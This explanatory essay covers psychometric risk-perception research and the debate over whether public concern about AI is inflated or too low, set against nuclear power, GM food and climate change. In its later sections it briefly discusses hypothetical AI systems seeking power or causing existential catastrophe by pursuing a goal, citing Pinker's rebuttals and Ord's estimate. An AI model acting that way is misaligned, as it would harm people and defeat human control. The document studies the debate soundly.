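# Where people place AI on the dread and unknown-risk scales, and whether that makes concern too high or too low

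## How the psychometric paradigm rates hazards and draws a risk map

The psychometric paradigm is a survey method for studying perceived risk, or how risky people think something is, as distinct from its recorded harm. Psychologists in Eugene, Oregon, chiefly Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, developed it in the 1970s. Researchers ask people to rate many hazards, from bicycles to nuclear reactors, on qualities called risk characteristics, such as whether people run the risk voluntarily, whether it is new and how much people dread it. They then use a statistical procedure to condense the ratings into a few underlying factors, usually two, and plot each hazard as a point on a "risk map".

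One axis of the map is dread risk, which combines gut-level dread, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and, in later studies, lack of control. The other is unknown risk, which is higher for hazards that seem new, delayed in their effects, unobservable, and poorly understood by science or by the people exposed. According to Fox-Glassman and Weber's *What makes risk acceptable* (2016), hundreds of studies since the 1980s, on subjects from avian flu to genetically modified food, have cited the two factors.

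The early lists of hazards included nuclear power and, soon afterwards, genetic engineering, but neither AI nor climate change. Surveys have since rated AI on the same qualities, and people who argue over whether the public worries about AI too much or too little often compare it with those three hazards. The value of that comparison depends on how researchers draw the map.

### The gap between experts and lay people

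The research tries to explain why lay people and experts rank the same dangers differently. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) asked three lay groups and a panel of experts to rate 30 activities and technologies by risk. The lay groups were members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation) and their spouses, college students, and members of the Active Club, a business and professional association. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, also by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, reprints the full ranking, and seven of its rows show the pattern. Rank 1 is the riskiest.

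| Activity | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Handguns | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| Electric power (non-nuclear) | 18 | 19 | 19 | 9 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

All the groups rated cars and handguns as high risks. Experts rated nuclear power as less risky than the lay groups did, though the lay groups also disagreed among themselves, with the Active Club ranking it only eighth. Experts were more worried than the lay groups about X-rays.

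The researchers compared the ratings with technical estimates of annual deaths, which they found for 25 of the 30 activities. The experts' ratings followed the estimates so closely that the experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean annual deaths. The lay ratings followed the estimates only moderately. Ignorance of the death toll is not a good explanation for this weaker match, because Slovic and colleagues report that lay people asked directly about annual fatalities give figures somewhat like the technical ones. When asked about "risk", the same people give answers that depart from the experts' fatality estimates and from their own.

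So lay raters were counting something besides deaths in an average year, and one candidate was the potential for disaster. Respondents estimated deaths in an average year and then said how much worse a disastrous year would be. For nuclear power, almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths if next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study, the American government's assessment, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in a given year with 100 reactors running. An official review in 1978 concluded that the study understated its margins of error by an unknown amount.

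Disaster could explain only part of the pattern, since it plays little role in most of the 30 activities. It also doesn't explain why people picture disaster in one case and not another. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), the same three psychologists point out that diagnostic X-rays involve radiation and carry risks similar to those of nuclear power, yet people do not dread them and often underestimate their risks. They suspect that people dread nuclear power because they link it with nuclear weapons.

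### What the 1978 study asked people to do

The psychometric questionnaire began as a reply to the engineer Chauncey Starr, who asked in 1969 "How safe is safe enough?" and looked for the answer in economic data. He assumed that society reaches roughly the right balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, so that records of deaths and benefits show which trade-offs people accept. He concluded that the acceptable risk of an activity grows with about the cube of its benefits, and that the public tolerates risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with equal benefits, such as food preservatives. Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two co-authors doubted his assumptions, and in 1978 they put the question directly to 76 raters from the League of Women Voters in Oregon.

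Fox-Glassman and Weber, of Columbia University, later repeated the study with instructions as close as possible to the original, which show what raters had to do. They warned raters at the outset that this was "a difficult, if not impossible, task", but similar to voting on nuclear power or highway safety.

Each rater began by rating either risk or benefit. Those who rated risk considered the chance of dying as a consequence of the activity, including for people who don't take part in it. For electric power, for example, they included the risk to coal miners. Those who rated benefit considered jobs, money, enjoyment and health over a year, and left out the risks. Both groups first put the 30 activities in order, then gave the lowest a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion. A risk score of 20 therefore means twice as risky as the least risky activity, and 200 means twenty times as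 risky. The scale has no upper limit, and the highest average risk score in 1978 was 250.

All raters then judged, for each activity, whether its present risk was acceptable, too high, or low enough that it "could be riskier". Anyone who called the risk too high also wrote down how many times safer the activity would have to be, and anyone who thought it could be riskier wrote down how many times riskier. These answers give an adjustment factor. It is 4 if the activity ought to be four times safer, 1 if it is fine as it is, and ¼ if it could be four times riskier. Then

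acceptable risk = perceived risk ÷ adjustment factor

and an activity with a risk score of 50 and a factor of 2 has an acceptable risk of 25.

Half of the 1978 judgments were that an activity should be safer, 40% that it was acceptable and 10% that it could be riskier. Perceived risk had little relation to perceived benefit. Acceptable risk rose weakly with benefit (correlations of .42 among people who had rated risk and .31 among people who had rated benefit), which gave Starr some support.

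Finally, every rater scored all 30 activities on nine seven-point scales, completing one scale before starting the next. The table condenses the replication's wording.

| Scale | What raters had to judge | 1 means | 7 means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntariness | Do people take on the risk voluntarily? | voluntary | involuntary |
| Immediacy | Is death or injury immediate, or likely at some later time? | immediate | delayed |
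| Knowledge among the exposed | How precisely do the people exposed know the risks? | known precisely | not known |
| Knowledge in science | To what extent does science know the risks? | known precisely | not known |
| Control | Can you avoid death or serious injury by personal skill or diligence? | uncontrollable | controllable |
| Newness | Are the risks new and novel, or old and familiar? | new | old |
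| Chronic or catastrophic | Does the risk kill people one at a time, or large numbers at once? | chronic | catastrophic |
| Common or dread | Have people learned to live with it calmly, or do they dread it at gut level? | common | dread |
| Severity | If a mishap or illness does occur, how likely is it to be fatal? | certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal |

On the control and newness scales, a 7 is the reassuring answer, so anyone comparing scores across surveys has to check which way each scale runs. None of the nine scales measures how probable the harm is. Severity comes closest, but it measures the chance of death once something has already gone wrong.

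### From nine ratings to two coordinates

Many of these ratings are correlated. Hazards rated as voluntary, for example, also tend to be rated as controllable and well known, so the nine scales contain much less information than nine independent scales would. Factor analysis finds the smaller number of dimensions underlying the ratings. A small example with invented ratings shows the steps.

| Hazard (invented ratings) | Dread | Catastrophic | Unknown to the exposed | Delayed |
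| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ladder | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cable car | 6 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Food dye | 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Reactor | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Across the four hazards, ratings of dread and catastrophe correlate at .92, as do ratings of ignorance and delay. Correlations between the two pairs are weak. Dread correlates at zero with delay and .38 with ignorance, and catastrophe correlates at zero with ignorance and −.38 with delay.

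These studies use a form of factor analysis called principal components, which finds the weighted combination of scales that accounts for as much of the variation among the hazards as possible. It then finds a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. Researchers often rotate the resulting axes so that each scale lines up mainly with one axis. A scale's loading on a factor is the correlation between the two. In the example, after rotation, dread and catastrophe each load .98 on one factor, while ignorance and delay each load .98 on the other. The remaining loadings are .20 or −.20. The names "dread risk" and "unknown risk" are the researcher's interpretation of which scales load on each factor.

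A hazard's coordinates come from the same loadings. The ratings first have to become standard scores, which means subtracting the column's average (4 in every column here) and dividing by its standard deviation (2.55). The reactor's ratings of 7, 6, 7 and 6 turn into 1.18, 0.78, 1.18 and 0.78. The weight of each scale is its loading divided by the sum of the squared loadings on that factor, which is 2. The reactor's position on the dread axis is therefore

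0.49 × 1.18 + 0.49 × 0.78 + 0.10 × 1.18 − 0.10 × 0.78 = 1.0

and the corresponding sum for unknown risk is also 1.0, which puts the reactor in the top right corner of the map. The cable car lands at 1 on dread and −1 on unknown risk, the food dye at −1 and 1, and the ladder at −1 on both. The example comes out this evenly by design, and its two factors account for all the variation. Real ratings leave a remainder.

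The 1978 data also divide the scales between the two axes less neatly than later studies do. In those data, whose loadings Fox-Glassman and Weber reprint, the larger factor accounted for 59% of the variation and the smaller for 21%. Nearly all the scales loaded mainly on the larger factor, and risks that were involuntary, delayed, new, uncontrollable and unknown loaded strongly on it. The smaller factor mostly reflected lethality, which had a loading of .91. Dread and catastrophic potential loaded on both factors, slightly more on the larger (.67 against .60 for dread, .62 against .55 for catastrophe). The 1978 paper called the factors "technological risk" and "severity". Later studies established the now familiar split, which puts dread and catastrophic potential together on their own axis. Critics dispute how much can be concluded from the two-factor structure.

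### The 1987 map and what it predicts

The best-known version of the map comes from *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987), published in *Science*. It plots 81 hazards using 18 characteristics, twice the number in the 1978 questionnaire. The additions on the dread axis include threats to future generations, unequally distributed risks and benefits, and whether the risk is growing or hard to reduce.

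Nuclear reactor accidents, radioactive waste and "DNA technology" rate towards the high end of both dread and unknown risk. Microwave ovens, water chlorination and contraceptives are high on unknown risk but not on dread. Nerve gas, large dams and coal mining are dreaded but well understood. Bicycles and power mowers are low on both scales.

According to Slovic and colleagues, the higher a hazard scores on the map's dread-risk scale, the higher its perceived risk, the more people want that risk reduced and the stricter the regulation they want. Among 95 lay raters, perceived risk across 30 hazards correlated .81 with the desire for risk reduction, .71 with the likelihood that a mishap is fatal, .68 with dread and .30 with catastrophic potential. It was almost unrelated to voluntariness (−.05), control (−.07) and familiarity (.05). So novelty by itself did not make a hazard seem riskier to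 these raters, which is relevant to any argument that a technology frightens people because it is new. The experts' ratings were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics.

These correlations are calculated across hazards from ratings averaged over people, which hides disagreement. When Slovic and colleagues correlated the same variables among individuals judging a single hazard, the average correlation between perceived risk and dread fell from .68 to .19, and that between perceived risk and the desire for risk reduction fell from .81 to .43. For nuclear power, on which people do differ, the correlations were .24 and .58. Part of the drop is noise, because averaging smooths out careless answers and differences in how people use rating scales. Still, the map is better evidence about why a group worries more about nuclear power than about bicycles than it is about why some people worry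 about nuclear power and others don't.

The other prediction concerns accidents. Analysts had proposed modelling the social cost of an accident that kills N people as N raised to a power α. With α above 1, a single accident with 100 deaths counts for more than 100 accidents with one death each. Slovic and colleagues thought that no formula using only N could be right, and their main example was Three Mile Island. The 1979 reactor accident there killed nobody immediately and, on the estimates of the time, would cause few if any cancers. Yet it led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and higher construction costs, which together far exceeded the direct damage. On their account, people took the accident as a signal that nobody understood the technology well enough to control it. Signal potential is the degree to which people read a small accident as a warning of worse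 to come.

They first tested the idea in a small study. Twenty-one women rated ten hypothetical accidents, five of them routine and five that hinted at a deeper fault. The routine accidents included a bus that skids on ice and kills 27 people, and a meteorite that hits a stadium and kills 4,000. The others included a partial core meltdown with the radiation contained (one death) and a mysterious illness among recombinant DNA workers (ten deaths). The women's ratings of suffering rose with the number of deaths. The death toll made no difference to how much an accident would worry them or how much effort they thought society should spend on preventing another. Those ratings depended on what the accident revealed about the hazard.

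In a larger study, 78 students rated 30 hazards from the map on how far an accident with one or two deaths would serve as a warning to society that similar or more destructive mishaps were likely. These ratings of signal potential correlated .58 with the dread factor, .71 with the unknown factor and .92 with the two combined. The squares of the two separate correlations add up almost exactly to the square of the combined one, as they should if the factors are independent. The unknown factor was the stronger of the two here, although it was only weakly related to perceived risk in general. When a technology is high on both factors, a minor failure can have very large consequences for its industry, and Slovic and colleagues concluded that great expense might be justified to prevent small but frightening reactor accidents.

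Both studies asked about imagined accidents. The students' ratings of signal potential correlated at .94 with their ratings of how serious an accident would be, so they may hardly have distinguished the two questions. Three Mile Island is better evidence that the effect occurs outside the questionnaire.

### The 2013 replication

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 questionnaire online in August 2013 and published the results in 2016. They recruited 83 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and dropped eight who were clearly not reading the instructions. Of the remaining 75, 33 started with risk and 42 with benefit. The group was more diverse than the League of Women Voters sample, though 52% were Democrats.

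The order of the 30 activities had barely changed, with rank correlations between the two studies of .83 for risk and .91 for benefit. Handguns now had the highest perceived risk, with a mean score of 77, followed by nuclear power at 64 and smoking and fire fighting at 56.

By 2013 the pattern of nuclear power's ratings had changed more than its rank. It was still the most dreaded item on the list (5.28 on the seven-point scale, against an average of 2.84), the least controllable and the most likely to be fatal. But its mean rating for how well science knows the risk was 2.47, almost the same as the average of 2.40 and close to the "known precisely" end. In 1978 nuclear power had been an outlier on both dread and unknown risk, but in 2013 it ranked only tenth of the 30 items on unknown risk.

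The dread factor also accounted for more of the variation than it had in 1978, 37% compared with 21%, while the unknown factor's share fell from 59% to 47%. Lack of control and involuntariness, which had belonged to the unknown factor, now loaded on dread, in line with the studies of the 1980s. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that the two factors together explained 60% of the differences in perceived risk between activities. Perceived risk rose with dread and fell with the unknown factor by about the same amount.

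That last result does not fit well with the idea that people fear what they do not understand, but the list of activities limits what it can show. All 30 activities were familiar by 2013, and none was a new technology. Those at the unknown end were things like food colouring and preservatives. A separate analysis, using the nine scales individually, did find higher perceived risk for newer activities, by about 14 points for each step on the scale. It also found higher perceived risk where people had more control. With nine overlapping predictors and only 30 activities, neither estimate is very reliable.

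The link between perceived risk and the wish to reduce it was much weaker in 2013 than in 1978. The adjustment factors, which are how many times safer people think an activity should be, correlated .66 and .75 with perceived risk in 1978, depending on which group had supplied them. In 2013 the correlations were .19 and .25, and neither was statistically significant. The 2013 raters who had judged risk thought nuclear power should be 2.5 times safer, but they gave handguns, which they considered riskier, a factor of 1.1, or almost no change. Some of the factors are hard to take at face value (12.4 for police work, 12.1 for skiing), so a small sample and a confusing task may partly explain the weak correlations. Even so, the evidence that people want the most reduction where they see the most risk is now weaker than it was.

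Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that neither study was large enough for a quantitative comparison of the two maps. They suggest that regulation, better technology and greater public knowledge may have moved nuclear power down the unknown axis, but they cannot separate these explanations with their data.

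## The view that AI is feared too much, as nuclear power and genetic engineering were

On Slovic's 1987 map, nuclear reactor accidents and DNA technology both sit high on dread and on unknown risk. Several writers think that the public greatly overestimated the danger of these two technologies and is now doing the same with AI. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. People see AI as new, poorly understood, imposed on them and potentially catastrophic.
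2. Hazards that people see in this way have drawn more concern than their harm warranted. Nuclear power and genetic engineering are the main examples.
3. So concern about AI is probably inflated too.

Over-concern means concern above some benchmark, and the argument uses a different benchmark for each precedent. For nuclear power, it is deaths per unit of energy, compared with the fuels that reactors would have replaced. For genetically modified (GM) food, it is the findings of scientific safety reviews. The argument relies on these precedents because advanced AI, meaning future systems that could match or exceed people at most tasks, has no record of deaths, and experts' estimates of its risk differ widely.

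### Who makes the argument

The computer scientist Andrew Ng makes this argument most directly in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He writes that oil companies worked for years to spread fear of nuclear energy, that overblown safety concerns then held back reactor building, and that millions of people died early from air pollution caused by other energy sources. He wants to prevent "a similar fate" for people who would benefit from faster AI development. Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, makes the same comparison in The Fulcrum's *Fear of AI Makes for Bad Policy* and blames fear for making the United States "a laggard in nuclear energy".

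In an interview for Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I.*, the economist Robin Hanson connects AI to both precedents. He says new toasters don't scare people much, but technologies that threaten to change society fundamentally do: "Think genetic engineering or nuclear energy." He attributes the fear more to the scale of the change than to its novelty, which fits the weak link between familiarity and perceived risk among Slovic's lay raters.

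In a newspaper essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker calls annihilation by AI "the 21st-century version of the Y2K bug", a fault in old software that stored years as two digits, so that a program might read 2000 as 1900. Experts predicted that planes would fall and nuclear plants would melt down, and the world spent about a hundred billion dollars on repairs. Pinker was in New Zealand at midnight, and nothing happened. He thinks people overestimate such dangers because they overrate whatever they can easily picture and give bad news extra weight. Commentators also have a reason to sound grim, because predicting disaster makes them seem responsible while being measured makes them seem complacent. Pinker also distrusts gut feelings about nuclear power and GM organisms, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson agrees with him there in *Review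 of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*.

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, is more concerned with the harm caution can do. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he points out that nobody would have flown if the Wright brothers had insisted on perfect safety, and that the harm from not acting is real even though it is hard to measure. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, describe the public reaction to AI as a "technopanic", though they add that the label does not mean AI is harmless. Some of their evidence concerns incentives to promote fear. A Guardian editor reported that an article on AI's worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on the best cases, and AI companies can make a product look impressive by calling it dangerous. Their examples of fear producing bad policy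 are the wartime internment of Japanese people in the United States and domestic spying after the September 11 attacks, which provide little evidence about how people judge new technologies.

Others trace the fear to culture. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes today's alarm partly to nuclear war, through films such as *Dr. Strangelove* and *Godzilla*. An essay from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, goes back to Prometheus and Frankenstein. Neither history shows whether the fear is mistaken, since people tell stories about real dangers as well as imaginary ones.

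### The nuclear power precedent

The lay groups in the early surveys rated nuclear power as much riskier than the experts did. The experts were closer to the truth if risk is measured by deaths per unit of energy. Our World in Data, a statistics site, estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly from air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, including deaths from the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. A terawatt-hour is roughly the electricity 150,000 Europeans use in a year. An article in Gizmodo puts the death rate for oil at more than 600 times that of nuclear power.

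Three Mile Island is the best-known case of fear changing policy. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, note that the presidential commission on the accident expected it to cause less than one case of cancer. They add that *The China Syndrome*, a film about a narrowly averted reactor disaster, came out the same month and gave the public a vivid picture of what could have happened. On their account, the accident ended construction of new American nuclear plants for 30 years, and the coal and oil plants that utilities built instead "surely caused many more health problems".

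That account puts too much of the blame on fear. American utilities had begun cancelling reactor orders in the mid-1970s, when building costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. Some of the coal plants would have been built anyway. Ng's estimate of "millions" of deaths has the same weakness, because it depends on how many reactors a calmer public would have accepted and which fuels they would have replaced.

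Japanese citizens already regarded nuclear power as a high risk before the 2011 Fukushima accident. Kim, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Searching for New Directions for Energy Policy*, describe surveys from 1983 to 2007 in which female clerical workers consistently rated nuclear power as the riskiest energy source, while researchers' ratings changed with events such as Chernobyl. Over three decades, 20–30% of Japanese respondents held negative opinions of nuclear power, but four to six months after Fukushima, 70% did.

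In South Korea, where 24 reactors supply about a third of the electricity, Moon Jae-in promised during his 2017 presidential campaign to phase out nuclear power, mainly because of growing public concern about safety. He also promised to phase out coal and raise renewables to 20% of generation by 2030. So a country that turns against reactors does not necessarily replace them with coal, and the harm done by nuclear fear depends on what replaces them.

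### The genetic engineering precedent

Scientists themselves raised the first alarm about genetic engineering. In 1975 they met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on safety guidelines for recombinant DNA work, which joins genetic material from different organisms. According to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*, Paul Berg, one of the organisers, later wrote that researchers had since carried out such experiments without any major reported incident. A biotechnology industry followed, and genetically modified hormones reached the market from the mid-1980s.

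DNA technology was near the top of the unknown-risk axis on Slovic's map in 1987, years before most people could buy GM food. Wider opposition came in the 1990s, when GM crops reached farms and shops. European governments stopped approving new GM crops in the late 1990s and resumed in 2004. An international agreement, the Cartagena Protocol, set precautionary rules for moving living modified organisms across borders. *Risk-appropriate, science-based innovation regulations* records that governments adopted it in 2000 and that it took effect in 2003.

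Some of the opposition to GM organisms rested on a general argument about irreversible harm. Quillette's *Should We Be Worried About GMOs?* (2017) reports the view of Nassim Taleb, a writer on probability, that GM organisms "represent a public risk of global harm" because they could cause irreversible losses. He concludes that people should avoid them entirely until they are proven safe beyond doubt. The case for halting advanced AI often has the same form, which is the strongest resemblance between the two debates.

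Most scientists and policy elites consider GM products safe, according to *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance*. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research and found no substantiated evidence that foods from genetically engineered crops were less safe than other foods. By that standard, people who fear eating GM food are too concerned. Some opponents had other objections, such as farmers' dependence on seed companies, which a review of food safety does not address.

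Good safety findings and strict oversight have not ended concern about gene technology. Australia has had a gene technology regulator for over 20 years. IDM's *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years* reports that the technology still worries more than 60% of Australians, about as many as AI does, and recommends the regulator as a model for AI.

### Probability neglect

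The two precedents suggest that people sometimes fear a technology more than the evidence supports. One explanation is the tendency that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes in *Probability Neglect* (2002). When strong emotions are involved, people concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and think too little about how likely it is. In one of his examples, an agency has to decide whether to require labels on GM food. Its experts think the risks are insignificant, but the words "genetically modified" trigger strong feelings, and labels would probably change what people buy.

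The standard experiment comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked participants to imagine that they were about to take part in a study with some chance of a bad outcome, and to name the most they would pay to get out of it. For some the bad outcome was losing $20. For others it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock. Some people heard that the chance was 1%, others that it was 99%. The median answers were:

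| Bad outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

In the money version, the expected loss is 20 cents at 1% and $19.80 at 99%. People paid five times the expected loss at 1% and slightly less than the expected loss at 99%, so they overpaid to avoid the small risk but still responded strongly to the odds. They hardly responded to the odds of a shock. If avoiding a near-certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, but people offered about 70 times as much.

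Zeckhauser and Sunstein asked law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was one in a million for some students and one in 100,000 for others, and half the students also read a gruesome description of the cancer. For the one-in-a-million risk, students offered about $60 on average without the description and $210 with it, according to Reason's *Fear Itself*. The abstract of the published *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* reports that, when the description was vivid, the amounts did not vary even though one risk was ten times the other.

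These payments are hypothetical, and each person saw only one probability. Someone shown a 1% chance of a shock, with no 99% chance to compare it with, may have little idea what price is sensible. Sunstein himself expects people to give probability more weight when they can see what they lose by ignoring it, as frequent flyers do when they queue at airport security.

A larger difficulty for the argument about AI is that probability neglect can also cause too little concern. If people respond in much the same way to a 1% chance and a 99% chance, they will worry too much about the first and too little about the second, as Zeckhauser and Sunstein acknowledge in a footnote. So the effect can lead to too much concern about AI only if the chance of disaster is low, which is the point in dispute.

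Sunstein also makes an exception for uncertainty, which he distinguishes from risk because people can't assign probabilities to the outcomes. Under uncertainty, he writes, people "might do well to focus on the worst case". Someone who thinks that nobody can put a number on the danger of advanced AI can therefore accept all his findings and still reject the conclusion that AI is feared too much.

### Whether the precedents are a fair sample

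Premise 2 depends on how typical nuclear power and GM food are of the hazards that people dread and do not understand. Suppose we drew two such hazards at random and found that the public had over-feared both. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a chance from a few trials, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials. The chance that the next hazard drawn is over-feared too would then be (2 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2), or 75%.

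A writer looking for over-feared technologies will find nuclear power and GM food whether such cases make up 90% of the group or 10%. The two examples therefore tell us nothing about the proportion, and the rule gives 50%, the same as with no data. The same criticism applies to writers who think people fear advanced AI too little and choose climate change as their precedent. *A Detailed Critique of One Section* makes a more general charge of cherry-picking against Pinker's chapter on existential threats.

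A fair test would start from a list of hazards made before anyone knew how harmful they would turn out to be, such as Slovic's 81. A researcher could take the hazards that rated high on both dread and unknown risk in 1987, look up what is now known about their harm, and count how many had drawn too much concern. Ng, Frazier and Hanson don't attempt this.

In the 2013 replication, perceived risk rose with dread but fell with the unknown factor, which also casts doubt on the argument's assumption that both inflate concern. The unknown factor does predict signal potential (how far people take an accident as a warning of further risk) well, and Three Mile Island is the standard example. The precedents therefore support the prediction that the public may react very strongly to a minor AI accident better than they support the broader claim that its everyday concern is too high.

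AI may not worry people in the way that reactors did. Ng cites a British study that tested messages meant to raise alarm about AI, and reports that the message about human extinction largely failed. Messages about warfare, the environment, lost jobs and harm to children worked better. If he is right, much of the concern is about fairly ordinary harms. A comparison with reactor meltdowns would then fit poorly, which would weaken his own analogy.

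### Whether caution produced the safety

A low death toll may mean that a technology was never very dangerous, or that people were afraid enough to make it safe. Reactors have containment buildings, backup cooling and inspectors partly because the public and regulators worried. The scientists at Asilomar adopted their guidelines before the genetic engineering industry existed. If fear did make these technologies safer, the concern was not excessive, because it helped produce their good safety record.

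Pinker anticipates the objection that precautions prevented the disaster in the case of Y2K. He compares the programmers who took credit to a man selling elephant repellent who points out that there are no elephants around. His evidence is that many countries and small businesses did nothing to prepare and had no problems either. This is a good answer because the unprepared countries serve as a comparison group.

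The same test gives this view less support in the case of nuclear power. The closest thing to a comparison group is the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl, which lacked a Western-style containment building. It exploded in 1986, killed about 30 people within months and spread fallout over much of Europe. Caution evidently prevented some harm elsewhere. Even so, nuclear power's death rate of 0.03 per terawatt-hour, which includes Chernobyl, is hundreds of times lower than coal's. Public fear is useful when it leads to containment buildings but causes deaths when it leads utilities to build coal plants, and a single verdict on whether people worried "too much" hides this difference.

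Genetic engineering supports the sceptics better than nuclear power does. The US National Institutes of Health relaxed its recombinant DNA rules in steps from the late 1970s, and no disaster followed. If the early rules had been holding back a serious danger, relaxing them should have exposed it.

A clean record is better evidence against frequent harm than against rare and extreme harm. Suppose a technology had a 6% chance of causing a disaster each year. The chance of getting through 50 years without one would be 0.94 to the power of 50, or about 5%. Fifty years without a disaster therefore make a yearly risk of 6% unlikely, but they are compatible with a risk of 0.1%, which would be enormous if the disaster could end civilisation. Taleb's worry about GM crops concerned rare and extreme harm. Decades of people eating GM crops safely could not rule out such harm alone, so the answer to his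 worry comes mostly from biological knowledge of how the crops behave.

### The holders' replies

As well as comparing fear of AI with earlier fears of nuclear power and genetic engineering, Pinker argues that the disaster scenarios are implausible in themselves. He says the fear that AI will want power confuses intelligence with a drive to dominate. Natural selection gave people both, but a designed system need not want to dominate. The other fear is that an AI will wreck the world while single-mindedly pursuing a goal we gave it. Pinker replies that people able to build an all-powerful machine would have to be foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and that a machine able to rewire brains would have to be too stupid to understand an instruction.

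If those arguments are sound, the psychology of fear helps explain why so many people believe something false, but evidence that people are prone to panic doesn't make the arguments sound. Parts of Pinker's case are also out of date. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from the same book, he wrote in 2018 that he knew of no projects to build an artificial general intelligence, and he described each existing AI system as an "idiot savant" that could not move beyond its set task. In July 2023 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, set up a team to control "superintelligence" and promised it 20% of the company's computing power, as Weiss-Blatt and colleagues report. They treat this as an example of marketing through fear, but it at least suggests that leading companies now regard such a system as something to plan for. This undercuts Pinker's reassurance that nobody was trying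 to build one, though his argument about goals doesn't depend on that reassurance.

Another reply is that false alarms do harm. Pinker's examples are the arms race that followed a mythical "missile gap" with the Soviet Union and the invasion of Iraq over weapons that might have become nuclear. He adds that because attention is limited, exotic threats make climate change and nuclear war, which he considers real threats, seem less urgent. Freitas-Groff (2018), in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, objects that the arms race and Iraq do not show that discussing a danger is harmful. Pinker considers nuclear weapons a serious problem and presumably wouldn't want people to stop discussing them. Accusing a particular enemy may start an arms race, but talk of gradual disarmament should not, so the harm comes more from what people propose to do about a danger than from mentioning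 it. This seems right, but it doesn't answer Thierer's point about the harm of delaying technology.

Pinker's remarks about probability support his conclusion less well. He argues that nobody can calculate the odds of a highly improbable event in a complex system, so a figure such as 0.01 or 0.0001 only expresses the assessor's confidence. He also refers to exotic scenarios with "minuscule or unknown probabilities". But an unknown probability isn't necessarily minuscule, and if nobody can calculate the odds of an AI disaster, nobody can use them to show that concern is inflated. A lack of historical precedent is a poor reason to believe in the risks of a new technology, but *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, a reply to Pinker on a forum for effective altruists, argues that it is also a poor reason to dismiss them.

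The most persuasive evidence that people fear AI too much comes from products already in use, where accidents can be counted. City Journal's *The Techlash is Silly. We Still Have to Address It*, from February 2026, cites a poll in which two-thirds of respondents said they were afraid of driverless cars. Yet research has found Waymo's driverless taxis to be as much as 96% less likely than similar human-driven vehicles to be in crashes that injure someone, while car accidents kill over 40,000 Americans a year. Support in San Francisco has risen sharply as more people use the taxis. Although 96% is the most favourable result, fear of riding in these cars looks excessive when judged by injury crashes. The same article reports that AI developers also feed wider fears, for instance when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that AI could eliminate a large number of white-collar jobs.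 Thousands of ordinary journeys provide enough data to settle an argument about taxis, but there is no comparable data for advanced AI.

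## The view that advanced AI is feared too little, as climate change was

People who think the public fears AI too much tend to treat advanced AI's lack of an accident record as a reason for calm. Others think it explains why the public is not worried enough. Their precedent is global warming, which for years alarmed climate scientists far more than it alarmed voters. Their argument goes like this:

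1. A catastrophe from advanced AI has no precedent, no victims to picture and no date.
2. People judge dangers mainly by experience and feeling, and respond weakly to statistics, large numbers and distant events.
3. So people may say that such a catastrophe worries them, but they treat it as remote.
4. The danger is great enough to deserve more concern than that.

Steps 1 to 3 explain how people could neglect a great danger, but only step 4 makes the result under-concern, meaning concern below a stated benchmark. The benchmark here is expected harm, the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by its size. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a chance of about 1 in 10 that "unaligned artificial intelligence" will cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. If such a catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, a 1 in 10 chance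 would mean 800 million expected deaths, and even a chance a hundred times smaller would mean 8 million. Ord's figure is a personal judgement, though, and according to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, he does not precisely define "unaligned AI".

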